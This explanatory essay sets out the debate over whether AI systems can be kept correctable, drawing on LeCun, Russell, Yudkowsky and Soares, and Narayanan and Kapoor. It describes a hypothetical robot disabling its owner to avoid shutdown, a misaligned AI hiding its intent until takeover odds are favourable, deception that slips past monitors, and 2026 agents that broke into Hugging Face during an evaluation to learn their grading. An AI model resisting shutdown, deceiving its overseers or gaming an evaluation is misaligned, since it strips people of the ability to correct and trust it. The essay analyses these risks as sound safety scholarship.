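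Programmers who try to list every goal and preference for a self-driving car always end up with an incomplete list, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020). The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told the magazine that she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car's safeguard against hitting moving objects was badly specified. This failure also supports LeCun's position, because it was harmless and easy to see, and engineers could fix it.

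LeCun's safeguard would work better as a penalty on the result than as a list of forbidden acts. The robot would lose points for any reduction in the chance that the person switches it off, however the robot causes it. Suppose the penalty is twice the reduction. Disabling the person then yields 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and locking the door yields 0.999 − 0.018 = 0.981. Both are worse than the 0.99 the robot gets by doing neither, so the penalty discourages locking the door even if the designers never thought of it.

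This is a simple term of the kind LeCun had in mind, but it has side effects. Suppose a shorter route to the coffee machine gives the person less time to reach the switch, and so lowers the chance that the robot is switched off to 0.005. The shorter route would yield 0.995 − 0.01 = 0.985, so the robot would take the longer one. The designers would also have to tell the robot how to estimate that chance, and a robot that estimated it wrongly could disable the person without incurring the penalty. The researcher Steven Byrnes has since criticized LeCun's own design for not specifying what its safeguards would contain.

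Russell would instead leave the machine uncertain about the objective. He wrote in the debate that there was "no hope" of working out the right values beforehand and putting them into the machine. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports that he has also denied wanting to install a single idealized value system. Under his approach, the machine should leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

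The coffee robot shows how uncertainty could help. Suppose the robot believes that in one case out of 100 fetching the coffee would do harm worth −10, perhaps because a child is in the way, and that the person will switch it off in exactly those cases. Going straight for the coffee then gives an expected value of 0.99. Disabling the person first gives only 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, because the robot would go ahead even in the harmful case, so it now has a reason to keep the off switch working.

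The benefit depends on what the robot believes about the person. If it thinks the person presses the switch at random, going straight yields only 0.99 × 0.89, or about 0.88, and the robot again disables the person. Russell's approach replaces the problem of writing down the right objective with the problem of giving a machine the right beliefs about people, which may be easier but still has to be engineered.

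Russell's robot example shows less about real machines than his tone in the debate suggested. He called it a simple mathematical observation that nobody could answer, and within the example that is true. But the conclusion depends on an environment in which somebody might switch the robot off and the robot can stop them with almost no downside. Zador questioned how often the world is like that, and Russell had shown only that such a world is possible. To make progress, they needed to specify a realistic environment and a range of objectives that designers might plausibly choose, then ask for how many of those objectives interference is the best plan, but neither did.

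### The objective of Facebook's feed

LeCun argued that people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface, and he cited Facebook, his employer, as an example of good practice. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He added that it had also acted against clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts directly from publishers.

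Russell replied that this proved his point. Facebook changed the objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine, yet Facebook had done so. Russell wrote that its platform was super-powerful, though not super-smart, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day.

LeCun called the story "unremarkable". He argued that laws, contracts and incentives are all imperfect stand-ins for what people want, so people must be able to change them, and that people do change them when bad side effects appear.

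The two were defending different claims, and the feed supports both. Facebook employed some of the best engineers in the field and still chose a bad objective, so incompetent designers are not the only ones who do. The feed also shows that a company can replace an objective after deployment without disaster. The repair matters more to LeCun's larger argument than the original mistake, because he expects mistakes.

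However, the feed is an easy case to fix. The software did nothing to preserve its old objective, and engineers could edit it whenever management agreed. Russell conceded that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset it. He pointed to the company as the obstacle, because it has its own fixed objective, profit, and nobody can simply switch it off. A change that reduces clickbait and keeps users happy may suit that objective, but one that costs the company a lot of money probably will not.

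It is also unclear how quickly the repair came. LeCun wanted objectives that people can change quickly, but he didn't say how long Facebook had pursued clicks before it noticed the harm, or how much harm the company had done by then. Russell thought such harm was especially hard to measure, because a system can manipulate what people prefer and believe. If users come to want what the feed gives them, their satisfaction is no longer good evidence that the feed is working well.

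### Laws for people and companies

LeCun described guardrails as a much older practice. People teach children how to behave, he wrote, and pass laws that give adults a reason not to steal. They even constrain companies and governments, which he described as superhuman and superintelligent entities. He concluded that the problems Russell described "have nothing to do with AI per se" and belong to law, economics, policy and ethics as well as to the control of complex systems.

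Laws work largely through the threat of punishment. If a thief stands to gain g, faces a fine of F and gets caught with probability q, the law deters the theft when

q × F > g.

A thief can reduce the chance of punishment by hiding the evidence, but a penalty inside a machine's objective applies every time the machine considers the act, without anyone having to detect it. This favors LeCun's side of the argument.

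When somebody finds a loophole in a law, though, a judge can consider the law's purpose, and the legislature can close the gap. A hard-wired penalty covers only what its wording covers until someone rewrites it. Bengio hoped machines could learn values instead of following hard rules, which he thought might make them more robust to unforeseen cases. He wanted to treat companies the same way, fining them for damaging the common good even when they had broken no law.

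Laws also need to prevent less than guardrails would, because most people would not kill their neighbours even if murder were legal. LeCun wrote, correctly, that education and laws complement the terms that evolution built into people's objectives, but a machine starts without those terms. Its designers would have to supply the ordinary decency that lawmakers take for granted, and would still face the problem of writing it down.

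The comparison is closer for companies, which can be richer and better informed than the officials who regulate them. Russell gave the example of the fossil-fuel companies, which he said had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had run a campaign that outwitted everyone else. "They didn't win the academic argument but they won in the real world", he said.

He connected this to *externalities*, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the damage from a factory's smoke. In his terms, an externality is a variable missing from the company's objective. Governments can measure pollution fairly easily, and taxing it in effect adds the missing variable. Russell granted that this can correct the problem, unless the offender is too powerful.

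The example damages LeCun's argument because it meets the conditions he considers favourable. The harm grew slowly, scientists identified it, and governments had the legal power to act. Governments had decades to change the incentives but did not change them enough. Gradual change gives people time to correct a bad objective, but those who benefit from that objective may use the time to prevent the correction.

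The fossil-fuel example is weaker as evidence about machines. The companies sold something that billions of people wanted, and many voters opposed higher fuel prices, so the companies did not cause the delay alone. Companies also have owners, staff and legal rights to defend their interests, and a machine has none of these by default. It could gain similar protection if its owner profited from it or its users came to depend on it, and people would then be defending the machine's bad objective.

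### Common ground in 2019, and what would settle the rest

By the end of the debate, the participants agreed on much. Bengio accepted LeCun's point that people must be able to update objectives. Zador agreed that alignment was important and not yet solved. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher more optimistic than Russell, called it a research challenge. Russell did not claim that every misaligned system is beyond repair. Bengio thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle the problem, but he was not certain.

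The remaining question was whether correction can keep up with increasingly capable machines. This is partly a question of fact that an experiment could address. Researchers would give a machine a task, an off switch and several ways to interfere with the switch, then penalize only some of those ways. If the machine also avoided the unpenalized ways, its designers would not need to list every way to interfere, and LeCun's confidence in simple safeguards would look justified. If it switched to an unpenalized way instead, and more capable machines found more of them, Russell would be right that patching an objective does not make it safe.

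Nobody could have run a convincing version of that test in 2019. LeCun pointed out that machines that devised new strategies to meet an objective existed only in games and simple simulations. In 2023 Russell told Time that what mattered was whether real general-purpose AI arrived before people knew how to make it safe, and that it now seemed much more likely that the AI would come first.

Tests in which weak machines left their off switches alone would give LeCun's view limited support. Researchers would also have to show that the machines could have interfered successfully. Otherwise, the machines might have left the switches alone because they had no opportunity to interfere, rather than because their objective was good.

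## The case that there is only one try

A machine that leaves its off switch alone because it can't reach the switch may still have an unsafe objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend this point to every method of making AI safe. They argue that builders can test a method only on systems too weak to do lasting harm, and must then rely on it for the first system strong enough to do it. If the method fails then, nobody will be able to fix it.

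Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded and Soares later led. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

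His argument starts from the way developers train an AI, by letting it act and correcting what it does wrong. They can't do this with a system whose first serious mistake would kill them, so they have to train it in conditions where people would survive its mistakes. The good behaviour it learns there must then persist in dangerous conditions it has never met. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a *distributional shift*. Some faults may appear only after the shift. For example, a system may have no real chance to replace its makers until it is already dangerous.

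Developers could avoid the critical try by building only weak systems, but Yudkowsky expected others to build stronger ones. He thought that five more organisations would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He repeatedly used Facebook AI Research, LeCun's laboratory, as his example of an organisation that would go ahead.

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out one very large and useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for proof of safety. He also thinks people could work out how to make superintelligence safe in a century if they had unlimited retries. He compares the problem to the history of neural networks, most of which used a complicated function called a sigmoid for decades before researchers established that a much simpler one, max(x, 0), worked better. Safe AI may depend on equally simple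 ideas that people will not have found by the time they need them. Yudkowsky and LeCun both expect trial and error to work if people get enough trials, but they disagree about whether people will get them.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion, reproduces passages from the book and its web supplement. In these passages, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the earlier period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. In the later one, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

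This division does not depend on a sudden leap in ability, so the argument would still stand if LeCun is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a forum post defending the book, notes that the AI in the book's scenario cannot improve itself much until well after it has taken power from humanity. A commenter on a forum page about the review *More Was Possible* adds that this AI, called Sable, considers improving itself rapidly but holds off because it has not solved its own alignment problem.

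Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can shake a probe on a test bench, put it in a vacuum chamber and simulate its flight, but nobody can physically repair it after launch. *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?* gives an early version of the comparison, in which an AI that goes wrong may be too "high" for anyone to reach and fix. It also compares the strain that a launch puts on a rocket's parts to the strain that greater intelligence puts on a program, which may break things that held up in a clumsy robot.

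Small mistakes do destroy probes. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported the effect of the thrusters in imperial units and another read the figures as metric. But NASA could learn from the loss and launch another probe, so its space programme had more than one try. The comparison therefore supports the claim that some machines can't be repaired once they are in use, but the claim that there will be no second machine needs separate support.

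Engineers also repair probes by radio. In 2024 they restored Voyager 1, which was sending back unreadable data from beyond the planets, by moving some of its code away from a failed memory chip. Such repairs work as long as the probe still accepts instructions. Builders can likewise design an AI to accept corrections, but unlike the probe, an AI could have a reason to prevent them, as Russell's coffee robot did.

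Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, when they have robust tools and a theory that predicts well. Before the first nuclear test, for example, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility they could not test on a small scale. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it would not happen, and they were right. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

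The book's supplement also compares the AI to a person. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out. You would learn little from the trial about what he would do with an army, because he never had the option of ordering soldiers to intimidate parliament.

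### Yudkowsky, LeCun and the untested airliner

Yudkowsky and LeCun argued on Twitter in 2023. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* records part of the exchange in its comments. LeCun again compared AI to corporations, which people control through law. Yudkowsky replied that a corporation is not much of a superintelligence, because people "scale very poorly". He doubted that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance.

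If he is right, centuries of regulating companies have given people little practice with anything far cleverer than themselves. One commenter partly disagreed. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of players from around the world guided by grandmasters, which suggests that numbers add little in chess, but the commenter thought most economic work is more like fighting a war, where extra people help a great deal. On that view, companies are superhuman in some respects, though perhaps not at finding loopholes or deceiving a regulator, the abilities that matter most here.

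In posts from the same period, LeCun called a sudden takeoff "utterly impossible". He wrote that, at worst, people would find no good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". A commenter pointed out that this means people will see the threat and stop, which differs from saying there is no threat. The commenter thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get, and how reliably a company like Meta would hold back.

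Deciding not to deploy a system might also come too late. Yudkowsky's critical try begins when somebody runs a dangerous system, whether or not the public can use it. His examples include a system that gains unauthorised access to the internet, which could happen while its makers are still training or testing it. LeCun's answer works if builders can recognise the danger before they run the system at full strength.

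LeCun gave TIME a fuller answer later that year. He compared Yudkowsky's scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, filling it with a thousand people without testing it, and hoping it did not blow up, which he said "would be stupid".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that builders will skip testing. But Yudkowsky assumes that they will test, and doubts that their tests can include the conditions that matter. A test pilot flies a new airliner at the same height and speed as later passenger flights. If it crashes, the crew may die, but the engineers survive to study the wreckage. The test is realistic, and the harm it can do is limited. Yudkowsky thinks no test of a superintelligence can be both realistic and limited in harm, because a weak system is safe to test but differs from the strong one, and testing the strong one endangers everyone.

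### Whether testing weaker machines closes the gap

In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argued that people will have more than one try if progress is continuous. *Contra Collier on IABIED* answers with the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers could draw on a lot of useful experience with earlier spacecraft, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. Likewise, it argues, failures with weaker AI are practice at an easier task. Collier replied in the comments that she did not think gradual progress would definitely save people, but she thought there was a strong argument that it might, which the book had not adequately addressed.

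An alignment researcher makes that argument at length in *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researcher expects many generations of Bob, each given real work. One will be an intern, a later one a manager, and an even later one perhaps the mayor of a town. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks people are much more likely to see increasingly large failures. If things still ended badly, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

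He or she also expected useful gaps between the stages. In cybersecurity, for instance, AI might match a top expert, then a top team, then a leading state's hackers. Defenders would have AI too.

Critics in the same discussion replied that conditions change at the threshold where a takeover could succeed, however smoothly ability grows. Even if builders catch an AI scheming, retrain it and improve their monitoring many times, they cannot tell whether the last round of training removed the problem or whether their monitors missed a brief step in the AI's reasoning where it set aside a takeover as hopeless for now. The monitoring gets its final test at that threshold, and nobody can repeat the test after a failure.

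Some simple algebra shows when a misaligned AI would give itself away earlier. Suppose it gains G if a takeover succeeds and loses L if it fails, and puts the chance of success at p. An attempt is then worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

If a misaligned AI would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it waits to act until its chance of success exceeds 50%. If it would lose 19 times as much, it waits until that chance exceeds 95%. Until then it behaves just as an aligned AI would, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

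But an AI that expects its makers to replace it soon has little to lose. If L is only a twentieth of G, it makes an attempt once its chance of success passes about 5%, and most such attempts fail where people can see them. One critic accepted that people might get a warning this way. Gradual progress therefore helps more if some misaligned systems act early than if they all wait. The researcher thought it unlikely that one generation would hold back so that a later one could act. These warnings would still be risky, since one attempt in twenty would succeed if the AI had judged its chances correctly.

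Builders could also try to bring out dangerous behaviour early by making a weak AI believe it has a real opportunity to do harm. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps if researchers foresee all the later problems, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work outside it. Doing all of this would be hard, but partial success would still remove some of the danger.

The critics are right that some AI will be the first that could succeed in causing a catastrophe, and that no earlier test will have covered its exact situation. But that doesn't mean the methods will probably fail there. As one participant observed, a machine that works in America usually works in Australia. A new setting is dangerous only if it differs in ways that matter, and the one-try argument doesn't establish how likely that is. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of disaster because he also believes that current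 methods don't give an AI the goals its makers intend.

### When errors cost more each time

Yoshua Bengio made a milder form of the argument in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He worried that errors do more harm as systems and organisations gain power, and added that this does not leave "much time and warning to react".

Bengio's version doesn't involve a threshold or an AI that bides its time. It would justify more safety research and a slower pace, a weaker conclusion than the worldwide halt to large-scale AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions, too, will by default not have time for "slow trial and error" if AI greatly speeds up change.

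### How small risks add up

An invented example, not a forecast, shows how much depends on the danger of each failure. Suppose people need n failures to learn how to make AI safe, and each failure independently has a chance q of being irrecoverable. Their chance of surviving the whole learning period is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each failure has a probability q of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 100 failures is 37% when q is 1% and 90% when q is 0.1%. Aviation needed many failures to become safe, and TIME added an editor's note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died along the way. But q was zero throughout, because no crash could have ended humanity.

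The engineering view assumes that early failures with AI will be harmless in the same way. If the first m failures carry no irrecoverable risk, the chance of survival rises to

(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

| Risk that a failure is irrecoverable | Chance of surviving 100 failures |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% |
| 0.1% every time | 90% |
| Zero for the first 90, then 1% | 90% |
| Zero for the first 90, then 0.1% | 99% |
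| Rising evenly from 0.02% to 2% | 36% |
| Zero for the first 99, then 50% | 50% |

Ninety harmless failures help as much as cutting the risk of every failure by a factor of ten. This large gain explains why LeCun can admit that designers will make many mistakes and still feel safe. In the row with a steadily rising risk, which corresponds to Bengio's worry, the early failures are almost harmless, but the later ones are dangerous enough to cancel the benefit. The last row is closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who would put the final risk far above 50%. People who had lived through 99 harmless failures would have good reason to feel confident, but their confidence would be misplaced because the final failure is so much more dangerous.

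People must also be able to learn something from early failures about later ones. If lessons from weak systems carry over well, builders might face only two dangerous failures instead of ten, and at a 1% risk each they would have a 98% chance of surviving. If the lessons carry over badly, builders must do much of their learning again at the dangerous stage. Failures in very weak systems are the safest, but people probably learn the least from them about strong systems.

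### What would show that q is near zero

The obvious way to estimate q is to count failures, but this requires many of them. If none of 300 independent failures is irrecoverable, a statistician can be 95% confident that q is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. The failures would have to involve systems capable of irrecoverable harm, since a chatbot's errors can't be used to estimate q for a much stronger agent. People can also count only the failures they survive, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks.

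Near misses are more informative. For each serious failure, investigators can ask how long it went unnoticed, whether people could still switch the system off, and what stopped it. A safeguard that would also have stopped a more capable system is good evidence for the engineering view. If the system stopped only because it was too weak to go further, the same fault may do much more damage in its successor. The AI incidents of 2026 allow a first comparison. It would support LeCun's confidence if people could still readily correct failures as systems grew more capable, and Bengio's concern if correction became harder.

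Researchers could also plant faults in models. One team would train a hidden bad objective into a model and give the model what looks like a real opportunity to act on it. A second team would try to find the fault without knowing what it was. If the second team kept succeeding with increasingly capable models, fewer faults would be likely to reach the dangerous stage. But a model may recognise a staged opportunity, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

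One participant in the discussion of the book wanted to see near-zero failure rates on today's safety tests before anyone builds stronger systems. Another warned that researchers who aim for zero will treat every drop in the failure rate as progress, even if the tests miss what matters. Researchers could avoid this problem by publishing, before they train each new model, which faults they expect it to show and which safeguards they expect to keep working. If these forecasts proved accurate over several generations, that would suggest that lessons from weaker systems do carry over to stronger ones. Repeated surprises would mean that builders still learn about each system only after switching it on.

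## The case that safety lies in the system around the machine

LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about whether builders can test a machine well enough to trust it, but both want builders to make the machine itself safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect most of the protection to come from outside the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that people should limit what AI systems may do and prepare society to cope with the failures that still occur.

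*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and it expects AI to change the world on that scale, over decades. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for the systems the paper describes, because they would think almost as generally as people do. The word matters less than the paper's underlying claim that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies.

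### What Narayanan and Kapoor propose

They separate the invention of AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. A method can improve quickly, but its use spreads only as fast as organisations change the way they work. Electric generators did little for American productivity until almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

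Adoption is even slower where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how much developers could expand road testing in each round.

LeCun expects gradual change because he thinks the machines themselves will improve slowly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument for gradual change would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. But their argument holds only if, as they wrote, the risks come mainly from deploying AI and not from developing it.

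Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should worry about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. A very capable system might gain power, and a powerful system might escape control. Alignment researchers mostly accept the first of these risks and try to make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

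They borrow many of their methods from computer security and safety engineering. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that books train tickets, for instance, could have a payment card with a low limit and no access to the user's email. A *circuit breaker* stops a program automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have a simple and reliable AI supervise a more capable one.

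Such limits partly avoid the problem with Russell's coffee robot. A designer who grants permissions only has to list what the robot may do, rather than think of every bad action to penalise. This advantage shrinks as the job gets broader, because an agent allowed to write programs and use the internet can do many things that nobody had in mind.

Some failures will get through anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor also call for *resilience*, which Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. This includes stronger defences for critical infrastructure, early-warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

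Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it. In May 2026, they added in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, but that AI has no comparable bottleneck.

### Where they agree with LeCun, and where they don't

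Like LeCun, they expect faults to appear while the stakes are low. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally and steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with anything important. They also share LeCun's hope that good AI will help against bad AI, for example by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

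A deceptive system would pass the early tests that the literal-minded robot fails. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers can examine a system's internal workings, and that the defences outside it remain in place even if the system is deceptive. Those defences improve on testing alone, because a limit on a payment card, for example, restricts a deceptive agent as well as an honest one, as long as the agent can't get round it.

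They disagree with LeCun about whether a safe model will be used safely. Their example is *phishing*, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. The attacker may ask a model to summarise someone's public profile and later to write that person a persuasive message. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the results. Access to more information about the user could improve the model's judgement, but it would violate least privilege and create another target for thieves. They therefore argue for relying more on email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

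The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the opposing argument that some outputs are harmful in themselves, so developers can prevent the harm most efficiently in the model. Working instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The phishing argument applies better to tasks with many innocent uses.

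The phishing example is also a weaker objection to LeCun's argument than it first appears. It shows that a model may lack the context to recognise a bad user. But an agent that forms a harmful plan of its own has access to the whole plan, so a guardrail inside it could in principle reject that plan. Narayanan and Kapoor say that outside defences will also protect people from misaligned machines, but the phishing example gives no reason to think that internal guardrails won't.

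Zuckerberg argues that companies already have enough reason to make AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree only where people can easily trace harm to a product. Their example is Cruise, a self-driving car company that had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. LeCun offered Facebook's feed as an example of timely repair, but Narayanan and Kapoor use social media to show that repair can't be left to the market. Researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds cause, so the companies faced less pressure, and regulators were slow to act.

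### Accidents in which every part works

The phishing model does what its developers intended, but harm still follows. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built a general theory of accidents around such cases. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because reliable parts can interact in ways no designer foresaw.

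In her model, human and automatic controllers keep a process within safe limits. Each controller relies on some picture of the process, and accidents often happen when that picture no longer matches reality. An investigator therefore asks which limit the system failed to enforce, and why everyone's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator also examines the managers and regulators who decide what engineers test and how much they spend on it.

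The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, flight 501, shows how this can happen. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference unit, which calculates a rocket's position and motion, from the successful Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, the rocket failed less than a minute into its flight.

1. A routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running after lift-off. Ariane 4's designers had wanted about 40 seconds of this so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had no use for it.
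2. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that. Ariane 5 followed a different path and picked up horizontal velocity much faster, so the number no longer fitted.
3. The program had no protection against this error. Engineers had identified seven such conversions and protected four. They left the other three alone to save computing capacity, after concluding that those values could not get too large.
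4. The backup unit shut down first and the main unit followed within a tenth of a second, because both ran the same program. Their designers had assumed that any error would come from a random hardware fault, for which switching to the other unit is the right response.
5. The main unit sent out a diagnostic message, which the flight computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over, the rocket turned sharply, and it began to break up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. It then destroyed itself, along with four scientific satellites.

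The unit had done what its specification required. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, and nobody had tested the unit against the trajectory. Even a perfect check of the unit against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

The backup's failure also bears on LeCun's argument that a catastrophe would take many mistakes at once. Suppose each of two units fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures has a cause that disables both. Engineers estimate the chance of losing both as about

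βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each unit fails once in 100 flights and the units share no causes of failure, both fail on the same flight once in 10,000. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 925 flights. On flight 501 the cause was entirely shared, so the backup gave no protection. Many AI products now run on the same few models, and a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first because the two share causes of failure.

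The Ariane 5 failure supports LeCun's argument in other ways. The rocket carried no crew, and the inquiry board reported within seven weeks. Engineers corrected the fault, and Ariane 5 rockets kept flying for another 27 years, but this was a failure that people could survive.

### Whether organisations can prevent such accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both *complex*, meaning their parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and *tightly coupled*, meaning one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can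 wait, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled one need to follow central orders at once. He argued that an organisation can't fully do both, and that extra safety devices may make things worse by adding parts that can interact.

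Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. They found that officers on a carrier normally give the orders, but when the deck is busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor may stop flight operations. So an organisation can switch between the two styles that Perrow thought incompatible.

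Leveson and colleagues later questioned how much this proves. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes, so their system is more loosely coupled than it looks. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, which leaves much less time for that kind of practice.

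Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals loosen the tight coupling that Perrow warned about, since reversible actions and spending limits give people time to respond. But using one AI to supervise another may add the complexity he also warned about.

### The replies, and the agent incidents of 2026

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. The group argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

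That figure measures how much AI is used, not how much it is allowed to decide. A doctor who consults a chatbot still decides on the treatment, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the machine's power is still limited. The group's point that AI companies can use their own newest models immediately, with little regulation to slow them, is harder to answer, because slow adoption elsewhere offers no protection from what happens inside those companies.

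The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human level. For more capable AI, it compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. By the same reasoning, limits on a machine much cleverer than its guards will eventually fail if the machine tries to defeat them.

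The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The group replies that people reasoned similarly about Covid-19 in early 2020 and lost time they needed. It argues that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger didn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor do support research on the danger and preparation for surprises, so in practice the two sides disagree mostly about whether to restrict AI before the evidence is in.

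Kapoor and Narayanan say that the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. He thinks AI is unusual because it develops abilities that even its makers don't anticipate. In their reply, they acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse, and their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

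The agent incidents of 2026 tested the theory more severely. In the best-known one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks.

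The first of these admissions matters most because their original argument depended on the long delay between inventing a system and giving it important work, and these agents did their damage before that delay had begun. Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project had warned of something close to this.

Kapoor and Narayanan hold that the rest of their view has survived. The agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. In their view, known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though they don't regard the control of more capable agents as solved. They would spend additional money on control before alignment, make companies liable for what their agents do, and set standards for how AI companies run themselves. If companies neglected available precautions, that supports Leveson's emphasis on management,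 but it also means that the people responsible for building a safe system around the machine may not do so.

### What would separate this view from LeCun's

Researchers could compare the two approaches by building two versions of a capable agent, one with broad access to computers and the best guardrails they could put into its objective, the other with narrow permissions and no special guardrails. Both would get the same tasks, including harmful jobs split into innocent-looking pieces. If the first version stayed safe even when it saw only one piece at a time, LeCun's confidence in guardrails would look justified. If it failed mainly on the split jobs while the second did little harm, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case.

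The researchers would then repeat the comparison with more capable agents. If the second version got around its permissions more often with each generation, external limits would be only a temporary defence, and safety would depend increasingly on the machine's goals.

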